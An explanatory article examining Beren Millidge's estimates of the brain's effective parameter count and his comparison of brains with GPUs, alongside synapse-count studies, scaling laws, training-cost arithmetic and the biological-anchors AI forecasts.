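# Beren Millidge's comparisons of brains and machine learning: scale, hardware and evolution

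## The three posts and the ideas they rest on

Beren Millidge is a computational neuroscientist turned AI researcher who has written three blog posts comparing the human brain with artificial neural networks. He received his doctorate from Edinburgh in 2021, then worked at Oxford with Rafal Bogacz on how brains learn, particularly whether they do anything like backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all artificial networks. In September 2022 he became head of research at Conjecture, a London company working on AI alignment. He helped found the safety organisation Apollo Research in May 2023 and left two months later to start Zyphra, a Californian company that trains open models. He is still its chief scientist, according to a customer case study from AMD, which makes the chips Zyphra uses.

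The first two posts date from Millidge's Oxford period. In "The Scale of the Brain vs Machine Learning" (6 August 2022), he asks how large the brain is in the units engineers use for their models, and what its size suggests about the distance to artificial general intelligence, a system with the breadth of human ability. He estimates that the brain has 10 to 30 trillion parameters, one to two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the large models of the day. He says that he is fairly uncertain and that the data are unreliable, but that he would be surprised to be wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude.

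Millidge published "How to Evolve a Brain" two days later. It is about how evolution could have built the brain region by region when every animal along the way needed a working brain. He labels the post mostly speculation and expects much of the detail to be wrong.

Millidge wrote "GPUs vs Brains. Hardware and Architecture" (9 April 2023) while at Conjecture. In it, he asks why brains and deep networks look so different if, as he thinks, they learn in much the same way. He attributes the difference to hardware, since brains run on living tissue and deep networks run on graphics chips (GPUs). He admits to stating this more strongly than he believes it but never says by how much, which makes the disclaimer harder to check than an error bar of one to two orders of magnitude.

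### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that signals by electrical pulses. It receives pulses from many other neurons, often thousands, and sends out its own pulse when their combined effect pushes its voltage past a threshold. Signals pass between neurons at connections called synapses. The stronger the synapse, the more an arriving pulse shifts the receiving cell's voltage. Synapse strengths change with experience, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns in them.

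An artificial neuron is a cartoon of this. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the neuron's parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors. A network's parameter count is very nearly its number of connections, because each connection has a weight and each neuron has only one constant. If each of 1,000 neurons takes input from 1,000 others, the layer has a million weights and a thousand constants.

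Treating one synapse as one parameter is appealing because both are the adjustable strength of a single connection, and because connections vastly outnumber neurons in both brains and large networks. Millidge calls the resulting total the brain's effective parameter count. The one-to-one ratio is a convention, and nobody has measured how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. A synapse is noisier than a number in a computer's memory, and it can change on several timescales at once. A transformer (the design behind today's language models) also applies the same weights to every piece of text it reads, whereas a synapse carries signals only between the two cells it joins.

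### How many neurons

Any estimate of the number of synapses in the brain starts from the number of neurons. For a long time, textbooks repeated a figure of 100 billion neurons that had no clear source. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists two years earlier. Most thought the question was settled, but none could name an original source.

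Brain tissue is hard to count because cells crowd together in some places and thin out in others. Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent got round this by destroying the structure altogether. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, turns a dissected region into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, from which small samples give a reliable total. A stain for a protein specific to neurons then separates neurons from other cells. Azevedo and colleagues applied the method to whole human brains in 2009, and these are the results as Herculano-Houzel reports them, with the last row obtained by subtraction:

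| Region | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex (the folded outer sheet) | 1,233 g | 82% | 16 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum (the dense structure at the back) | 154 g | 10% | 69 billion | 80% |
| Everything else | about 120 g | 8% | about 1 billion | 1% |
| Whole brain | 1,508 g | 100% | 86 billion | 100% |

The cerebellum contains four in five of the brain's neurons but makes up only a tenth of its mass. Nearly all of these neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a handful of incoming synapses each. That is why the cortex accounts for most of the parameters in Millidge's count, despite having fewer neurons than the cerebellum.

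The same work compared the human brain with those of other animals. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times heavier, because the neurons also get larger as their number rises, while in primates it is only 11 times heavier. A rodent brain of 1.5 kg would hold about 12 billion neurons, and a typical primate brain of that mass about 93 billion. The human brain has 86 billion, which is close to what one would expect of a large primate. Millidge takes this as a sign that nothing special happens at human size, and that still larger brains would probably be more intelligent.

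The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men, aged 50 to 71. With a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two groups differ in brain weight, sex and age, but Goriely finds no good evidence that any of these differences explains the gap, and suspects that unnoticed errors in the procedure may be part of it.

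The spread is wider for the cortex, which matters more here. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, collects three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and with individual brains ranging from 7.2 to 32 billion. A factor of two is still tolerable in an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten or more. The number of synapses per neuron and how much each synapse should count for are bigger concerns.

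### Scaling laws and the cost of training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how a model's performance changes with its size, its data or the computation spent on it. DeepMind's 2022 study of a language model called Chinchilla used this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The other letters are fitted constants. The DeepMind team put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so returns diminish steeply. Halving A/N^α, for example, takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

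The amount of computation in a training run follows a simple rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. As each token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token.

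Zyphra's own ZAYA1-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 0.7 billion of them for any one token. AMD reports that it was trained on about 20 trillion tokens. Since only the active parameters add to the computation, training took about 6 × (0.7 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model or train on more text. Data-optimal training uses the split that gives the best model, which the Chinchilla study estimated at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute rule gives C = 120N², so with a hundred times as much compute, the best model is only ten times larger and trains on ten times as much text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and used about as much compute but far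 less text.

Developers often depart from this ratio on purpose. ZAYA1-8B was trained on 2,500 tokens per parameter, 125 times the Chinchilla ratio. The extra training improves a small model, which costs less to run than a large one. It is hard to judge how good a model is from its parameter count without also knowing how much data it was trained on. Millidge raises this difficulty himself, because a person encounters far less text in a lifetime than a language model does in training.

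### Forecasting AI from biology

People were using the brain to forecast AI long before Millidge. The best-known early attempt is by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 1990s he estimated the retina's computing power by comparing it with programs that detect edges and motion, then scaled the estimate up by mass to the whole brain. He expected affordable computers to reach the required speed in the 2020s. He assumed that hardware was the main limit and that suitable software would follow.

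Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is a far more elaborate descendant. Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work. The foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. What follows draws mainly on Alexander's 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

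Cotra estimates how much computation is needed to train a human-level system, then forecasts when developers will be able to muster that much. She started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and averaged them, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The largest was all the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Tiny worms account for so much of that total that she could ignore every other animal. The guesses that carried more weight were based on a network that computes about as much as a human brain. They differed in how far ahead the network must learn to plan, from seconds to years, because longer plans take more computation to learn.

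On the supply side, Cotra projected trends in spending on training, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress (new methods that get the same result from fewer FLOP). Together, these determine the growth in "effective" compute. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had brought her own estimate forward to 2040.

Alexander concludes that nearly everything in Cotra's model held up except its rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra came close on spending and prices, but she had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, and the research group Epoch AI later put the rate at about 200%, a threefold annual gain. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the model's 3.6-fold. Alexander describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude between the start and the finish, which takes about 22 years to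 cross at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 at 10.7-fold. When an analyst named John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, the date of arrival moved to 2030.

Her low figure came mostly from one paper on how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for general ability, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system that does not exist yet. Her argument was sensible, but later work found that progress is slow on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and much faster at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

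Some of her critics' objections have held up fairly well. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model depended on one or two parameters, and briefly mentioned the thin basis for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those that forecasters now consider typical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors altogether and expected some new paradigm to make them irrelevant. Alexander sees no such paradigm shift so far, though he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner.

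Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the method, which is to set limits on the date. But those limits have to hold at the early end too, where Cotra's forecast failed.

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because it misjudged how much developers would learn to get out of each FLOP, and Millidge's comparison, which counts parameters instead, is open to the same mistake. The choice of anchors mattered little. When Alexander keeps only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, the forecast barely changes. ZAYA1-8B has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters and needed no more computation to train, yet AMD reports that it scored 91.9% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students that was far too hard for GPT-3. The score depends on a technique that uses extra computation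 on each answer, so part of the gain comes from how the model is run rather than from its parameters.

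## Counting the brain's synapses as model parameters

Millidge starts his estimate with the cortex, which has 16 billion neurons. Published figures for pyramidal neurons, the most common type there, range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. He uses 1,000 per neuron, partly because the other types probably have fewer synapses and partly because the number is easy to work with. This gives 16 trillion synapses, which he counts as 16 trillion parameters.

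He then multiplies by the rough share of the cortex that deals with each ability to get a figure for that ability. The cerebellum needs a separate calculation. It has granule cells, with about five synapses each, and about 15 million Purkinje cells, which receive the granule cells' signals through 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each. The last column below shows the results of using Millidge's inputs without his rounding, with Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts.

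| Region | Inputs | Millidge's parameters | Reworked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | 16 billion neurons × 1,000 synapses | 16 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Language areas | 6% of cortex | 0.4–0.7 trillion | 0.96 trillion |
| Vision | 30% of cortex | 3–5 trillion | 4.8 trillion |
| Hearing | 7% of cortex | 0.7–1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Cerebellum | Granule cells × 5, plus Purkinje cells × 10,000–100,000 | 0.5–1 trillion | 0.5–1.8 trillion |
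| Whole brain | All other neurons × 1,000, plus cerebellum | 10–30 trillion | about 18 trillion |

Millidge also estimates 0.1 to 1 trillion parameters each for the hippocampus, which handles memory and navigation, and the basal ganglia, which learn from reward. He pictures the brain as 10 to 15 specialised models in constant communication, the smallest about the size of the largest language models of 2022 and the biggest perhaps ten times that.

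Only the language figure does not follow from its inputs. Millidge counts three language areas out of about 50 in Brodmann's map, which divided the cortex a century ago by how its cells look, and gets 6%. Six per cent of 16 billion neurons is 960 million, but he uses 400 to 700 million, perhaps because he considers 6% a little high. Brodmann's areas also vary widely in size, so three of 50 areas need not make up 6% of the tissue. The discrepancy is only about a factor of two, much smaller than his stated uncertainty, but his main argument depends on this number.

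### The match with language models

Google's PaLM, among the largest language models when Millidge was writing, had 540 billion parameters, which is in the middle of his range for the brain's language areas. If a synapse is about as useful as a transformer parameter, the language models of 2022 should have been about as good with language as people. Millidge thought this was right to within a factor of ten or so. The models were much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, especially those requiring abstract logic or consistency over a long stretch. He concluded, with some surprise, that brains and machine learning models seem to perform similarly for a given number of parameters.

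This is a single data point, and both sides of the comparison are uncertain. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, while the Chinchilla ratio is 20, so a better-trained model could have matched it at a fraction of the size. Millidge acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying that if the brain follows a Chinchilla-like curve, human language ability should equal that of a 700-billion-parameter Chinchilla, about an order of magnitude beyond the best models of the time. The same synapse count could therefore mean that models had reached human level or that they were ten times short of it. Which is right depends on how well "trained" the brain's language areas are, which nobody knows.

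Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, finds the brain's language areas by scanning people one at a time while they read sentences and then strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences lie in the left frontal and temporal lobes and match the classical Broca's and Wernicke's areas only loosely. In *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind* (2020), Fedorenko and Idan Blank argue that Broca's area contains at least two different regions, one that responds to language and a neighbouring one that responds to almost any demanding task. The language areas respond only weakly while people do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some patients who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still do sums and play chess.

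A language model has no such division of labour. Its parameters hold the grammar of English along with the boiling point of ethanol and the plot of *Hamlet*, whereas a person stores most of that knowledge outside the language areas. PaLM is therefore being compared with tissue that mainly handles language, although it stores general knowledge as well. Millidge partly anticipates this when he suggests that logic and consistency depend on other regions. He also points out an error in the other direction, since Broca's area helps to control speech movements and so cannot use all its synapses for language. But leaving out the tissue that stores general knowledge looks like a much bigger error. If the relevant tissue were half the cortex, for example, the human figure would be 8 trillion parameters, about 15 times as many as PaLM has.

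### The mismatch in vision and hearing

By the same reasoning, Millidge estimated that the visual cortex has the equivalent of 3 to 5 trillion parameters, while good image classifiers had about 100 million and the image generator Stable Diffusion about 900 million. If brain and model parameters were equally useful, models would have to be three to four orders of magnitude larger to reach human-level vision. Yet Millidge thought the models of the day looked much closer to human level than that. Similarly, with little more than a billion parameters, OpenAI's Whisper transcribed speech nearly as well as people, though his estimate for the auditory cortex was several hundred times larger.

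Millidge offers two explanations. Artificial networks may be more efficient at vision, perhaps because they can share weights in a way the brain can't. Or the brain may be solving a much harder problem, closer to interpreting and generating video in real time than to labelling photographs. He suggests the same two explanations for hearing.

Weight sharing could account for a good part of the gap. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, slides one small filter over the whole picture, so a single set of weights can detect an edge anywhere. The brain has no known way to copy a synapse's strength, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. The convolutional network ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters but does about 4 billion multiplications per image, so each weight serves as roughly 160 connections. Counting connections instead of parameters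 would narrow the gap by about two orders of magnitude. Weight sharing might also explain why the comparison seemed to fit for language. Words arrive one after another, so the brain can use the same synapses on each of them, much as a transformer reuses its weights, whereas an image arrives all at once.

Recent evidence also gives the harder-problem explanation some support. Models can now make convincing pictures. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, US adults correctly identify AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, down from 71% for early versions of the image generator Midjourney. Reading pictures reliably has been harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96%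 to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer four related questions correctly on all four attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate, so the models may still see well most of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often vision fails in ordinary use. Other tests also suggest that vision is a weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests 24 models on 522 visual tasks and classifies 8,573 failed first attempts, about two-thirds of all first attempts if every model tried every task. Misjudging something visible, such as size or which way an object faces, caused 53% of these failures.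 Failing to infer something out of sight, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle or what had just happened, caused another 41%. Faulty logic caused only 5%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), whose 2,876 questions range from reading text to tracking objects, also finds consistent weaknesses on tasks that ordinary people solve reliably.

The 41% is the most relevant result for Millidge, because working out what a picture leaves out is close to the harder problem he described the brain as facing. But these results don't distinguish a shortage of parameters from a shortage of the right training. He said in 2022 that answering this would take scaling laws for visual models, which a benchmark of easy questions doesn't provide.

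### What a synapse is worth

Millidge's assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron is too low. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), researchers used an electron microscope to count synapses in tissue from the brains of five young men, then multiplied the density by the volume of the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cortex. They found an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of about 28 trillion. To check whether synapses disappear before a brain is preserved, they left the brains of five large animals unpreserved for two days, and the density fell by a statistically insignificant 3.9%.

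Most other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Aging and the human neocortex* gives about 150 trillion synapses. The reference database BioNumbers, in *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, links that figure to 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists a lower total of 60 trillion. At the high end, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses a density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which would come to about 330 trillion over the cortex's volume of roughly 500 cubic centimetres.

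*On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, then halves the product because every synapse belongs to two cells. Halving is correct if the number per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but wrong if it includes only the incoming ones.

The cortex's measured total of 150 trillion synapses gives it about nine times as many parameters as Millidge estimated. This is within the error of one to two orders of magnitude that he allowed for, but it removes the match with PaLM, because six per cent of 150 trillion is 9 trillion, or 17 times PaLM's size.

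A synapse might store less information than a parameter, which would lower the estimate. Millidge thinks a synapse probably holds only a few bits, while programmers usually stored weights as 32-bit numbers. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured this by comparing pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that joined the same axon (a neuron's output fibre) to the same dendrite (a neuron's input branch). The two synapses in a pair share the same history of activity, so they should be equally strong, and any difference in size shows how imprecisely the tissue sets a synapse's strength. The differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

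That is less than the 32 bits used to store a parameter, but a trained network does not use all 32 to hold information. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random data and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that measure, a synapse and a parameter hold similar amounts of information, so the one-to-one convention looks better than Millidge's caveat suggests. This comparison is tentative because Bartol and colleagues measured synapse size in a still image, and a living synapse often fails to transmit.

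The brain can store information in which neurons connect, as well as in how strongly they connect. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives a simple upper bound for the information in each synapse's location, the logarithm of the number of places where a new synapse could grow. A choice among 1,000 sites would store about 10 bits, roughly twice as much as the synapse's strength. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that treating the wiring as fixed leads to a massive underestimate of the brain's capacity. But in its conservative example, 10¹⁰ neurons can each make or break connections with 10 others, which adds only 10¹¹ bits, compared with about 7 × 10¹⁴ bits in the strengths of 150 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each. Whether wiring matters depends on how freely an adult brain can rewire itself, and the two papers' calculations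 make very different assumptions about that.

Dendrites are another complication, because inputs to a real neuron interact along these branches before they reach the cell body, whereas an artificial neuron adds up all its inputs in one step. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one rat pyramidal neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and found that they needed five to eight layers. When they removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, which make its response to one input depend on nearby inputs, a single hidden layer was enough.

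Most of what the imitating network had to learn was the physics of the cell, which is presumably much the same in every neuron of the type. A parameter count is supposed to measure what a system can learn from experience, so the result is a weak argument for raising the count by treating each neuron as a whole deep network. It is a much better argument that brains do more *computation* than a synapse count implies. Millidge concedes that dendrites may matter and that he has no good model of how. He is more confident that a neuron's other adjustable properties, such as its firing threshold, add little to the count, because even five extra learnable numbers per neuron would add only 0.5% to 1,000 synapses.

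Millidge calls the brain's learning rule a huge open question. Backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the final error, and a synapse probably has no access to that information. Since backpropagation is very efficient, his first guess is that the brain's method is worse, which would make each synapse worth less than a parameter. But evolution has had a long time to improve the brain's method, and he thinks it could even be better. Nobody can quantify the difference, though the gap between GPT-3 and ZAYA1-8B shows how much more developers can get out of each parameter with better methods.

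### What a brain-sized model would cost

Millidge estimates that training a network the size of the brain would cost $100 million to $1 billion. He scales up from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and assumes that cost rises in proportion to parameter count. A brain of 10 to 30 trillion parameters is 57 to 171 times larger, so his range implies that GPT-3 cost about $2 million to $6 million.

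Cost rises in proportion to size only if the amount of data stays the same. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. For a model with 20 trillion parameters, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Such a model would see one token for every 67 parameters, which is a terrible way to spend the money. Data-optimal training would take 20 tokens per parameter, or 400 trillion tokens:

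6 × (2 × 10¹³) × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 1,300 times as much computation. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what a developer could expect from Nvidia's H100, the bill would be about $67 billion. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Data-optimal compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so using 150 trillion synapses instead of 20 trillion would multiply the bill by 56.

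Developers have trained frontier models with far less compute than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That is at most 1/480 of the data-optimal figure for a brain-sized model. The limit covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

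A conventional network trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and the optimal amount of data would have about 0.9 trillion parameters. Real models are harder to compare with this figure, because many are mixtures of experts and the leading American companies rarely publish sizes. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active. Outsiders can only guess the sizes of closed models. Nesov thinks the Claude Opus 4 models may have about 450 billion active parameters. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Mythos has about 10 trillion in total and perhaps 800 billion active, based on the memory of the chips it probably runs on.

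Total parameters are a better match for synapses than active parameters are, since total parameters and synapse counts both measure how much a system can store, and most of the brain's neurons are also inactive at any given moment. By total parameters, Kimi K2 is about one-eighteenth of the reworked whole-brain figure. If the guess about Mythos is right, Mythos has reached the bottom of Millidge's range of 10 to 30 trillion, but the measured number of synapses in the cortex alone is still 15 times larger.

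## Brains and GPUs as hardware

Comparing parameter counts makes most sense if brains and models do much the same thing, and Millidge argues in his 2023 post that they do. In his view, both are large, fairly unstructured networks that learn mainly by predicting their own input. He thinks the cortex does this through predictive coding, in which neurons predict the signals they will receive and adjust their synapses to reduce the error. He attributes most of the visible differences between brains and deep networks to hardware, and few to the learning rule or the details of neurons.

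He presents this as an argument against *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020). She coined the term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Deep learning is one of her examples. For decades, ordinary processors ran neural networks too slowly, and the field took off only when researchers began using chips designed for video games, which she considers a fluke. She also warns that chips are becoming more specialised, which makes it harder to try ideas that don't suit them.

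Millidge agrees that hardware decides which methods work, but he doesn't think the outcome is arbitrary. He thinks successful methods adapt a few general principles of intelligence to the available hardware, and that physics determines much of that hardware's design. On this view, a different history of computing would have produced models that look different but do much the same job.

This is hard to test because there is only one history to examine. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips built for transformers will lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it. A writer on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, also thinks the hardware lottery continues, because today's chips are so good at multiplying matrices. Neither source shows that a neglected method would have done better.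 But Millidge concedes a good deal to Hooker when he describes brain-like hardware as a parallel line of technology that people have explored far less, since nobody knows yet whether it would lead to the same outcome.

### What the brain's limits produce

The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, because the body has to feed it and keep it cool. Every pulse uses energy, so it is efficient for neurons to fire slowly, connect sparsely and stay silent most of the time. Space is also limited, because every extra synapse needs physical room, whereas a GPU can handle a bigger calculation by taking longer.

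A brain also has to learn from events as they happen, with a batch size (the number of examples processed together) of one. A developer training an artificial network shuffles the data and averages over many examples before each change to the weights, so a single odd example does little harm. A brain gets its examples in order, and each is usually much like the one before. Artificial networks that learn this way tend to overwrite old knowledge with new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Millidge thinks the brain's elaborate memory systems exist partly to prevent this. Learning from life also has advantages, since a person can experiment to find out what causes what and often meets easy lessons before hard ones.

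Millidge's last constraint is that the brain computes on a sheet. Passing a list of signals through a sheet of synapses multiplies a vector by a matrix. A GPU can also multiply two matrices, which lets a transformer process many examples, and every word of a passage, at the same time. A brain has to take the words in order and carry the context forward in its activity. This limit seems to come from the synapses rather than the geometry of the sheet. Each synapse both stores a strength and computes with it, so it can handle only one signal at a time, and a solid block of synapses would have the same problem.

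### What the GPU's limits produce

Developers can give GPUs almost as much power and floor space as they like. But the chips are fast only at dense operations on large blocks of numbers, which multiply every entry whether or not it matters. Millidge suspects that most things in the world are unrelated to most other things, which would make many of a network's weights unnecessary. Researchers can indeed often delete a large share of them with little harm. The brain prunes its connections early in life, whereas a GPU keeps multiplying by numbers close to zero. He sees the same brute force in other design choices. Brains work on a problem repeatedly with the same circuits and attend only to what is important, while developers add more layers and let a transformer attend to everything.

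The other weakness is memory. A GPU keeps most of its weights in memory chips beside the processor and has to fetch each one before using it, at a rate limited by the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, the chip in Millidge's example, lists 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. It also lists a top speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, but the chip can reach this only if it can skip half the weights. Otherwise, according to the University of Tübingen's guide to its own H100s, the top speed is half that, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

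Suppose each weight takes up one byte. The chip can fetch 3.35 trillion weights a second, and for a single example it does two operations with each:

2 × (3.35 × 10¹²) = 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s

With one example at a time, the chip runs at 0.34% of its top speed, and its arithmetic circuits are idle the rest of the time. With a batch of 32 examples, it uses each weight 32 times per fetch and reaches about 11%. It reaches full speed with a batch of about 295. The real gain is smaller, because each conversation in a batch has its own working data, which the chip must also store and fetch.

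The H100's memory is also small compared with the brain's. Its 80 gigabytes can hold 80 billion one-byte weights. In his 2023 post, Millidge estimates that the brain has 1 to 10 trillion synapses, which at one byte each would fill 13 to 125 H100s. Eight months earlier, he had estimated 10 to 30 trillion parameters, at about one per synapse, which would fill 125 to 375 H100s. He doesn't explain why he lowered the estimate.

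Newer chips have much more memory. Nvidia's Rubin, announced in January 2026, has 288 GB, with a bandwidth of about 22 TB/s. The table shows how many chips of each kind it would take to store a brain at one byte per synapse.

| Estimate | Synapses | H100s | Power of the H100s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Millidge's 2023 range | 1 trillion | 13 | 9 kW | 4 |
| Top of 2023 range, bottom of 2022 range | 10 trillion | 125 | 88 kW | 35 |
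| 2022 estimate, reworked | 18 trillion | 225 | 158 kW | 63 |
| Top of 2022 range | 30 trillion | 375 | 263 kW | 105 |
| Measured synapses, cortex only | 150 trillion | 1,875 | 1.3 MW | 521 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a single rack could store the reworked estimate. But bandwidth lags further behind arithmetic speed than it did on the H100. Rubin has 6.6 times the H100's bandwidth, while Nvidia advertises 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on four-bit numbers, 25 times the H100's speed on eight-bit ones. Four-bit weights take half as long to fetch as eight-bit ones, but a batch of one would still use less than 0.2% of Rubin's advertised speed.

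### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models such as ZAYA1-8B and Kimi K2 avoid some of this waste. For each token, a small router picks a few "experts", which are blocks of weights, and leaves the others idle. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token, or about 3%.

This only partly weakens Millidge's claim that GPUs can do only dense operations, because each expert is a dense block. A GPU can efficiently skip a whole block, whereas a brain can leave out any single connection. The H100's ability to skip half the weights is similarly restricted, since the zeros must follow a fixed pattern of two in every four. Hooker gives scattered zeros as an example of an idea that doesn't suit current chips. Developers have adopted the kind of sparsity that suits these chips, and Nvidia used a 395-billion-parameter mixture of experts as one of its benchmarks for the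 H100.

The design doesn't reduce memory use either, because any token might need any expert. All of Kimi K2 has to be in memory, which takes 13 H100s at one byte per weight. For a single user, the design does reduce how much the chips read per token, from 1,000 GB to about 32 GB. In a large batch, however, tokens go to different experts, so it takes roughly 9,000 tokens instead of 295 to keep the chips fully busy.

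### How much arithmetic a brain does

Millidge thinks an H100 easily equals the brain in operations per second. The most thorough work on the brain's side of this comparison is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and Cotra drew on it for her forecast. His main method counts the signals that pass through synapses. He estimates that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each carry 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for what the brain does with each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match human performance with the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at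 under 10%.

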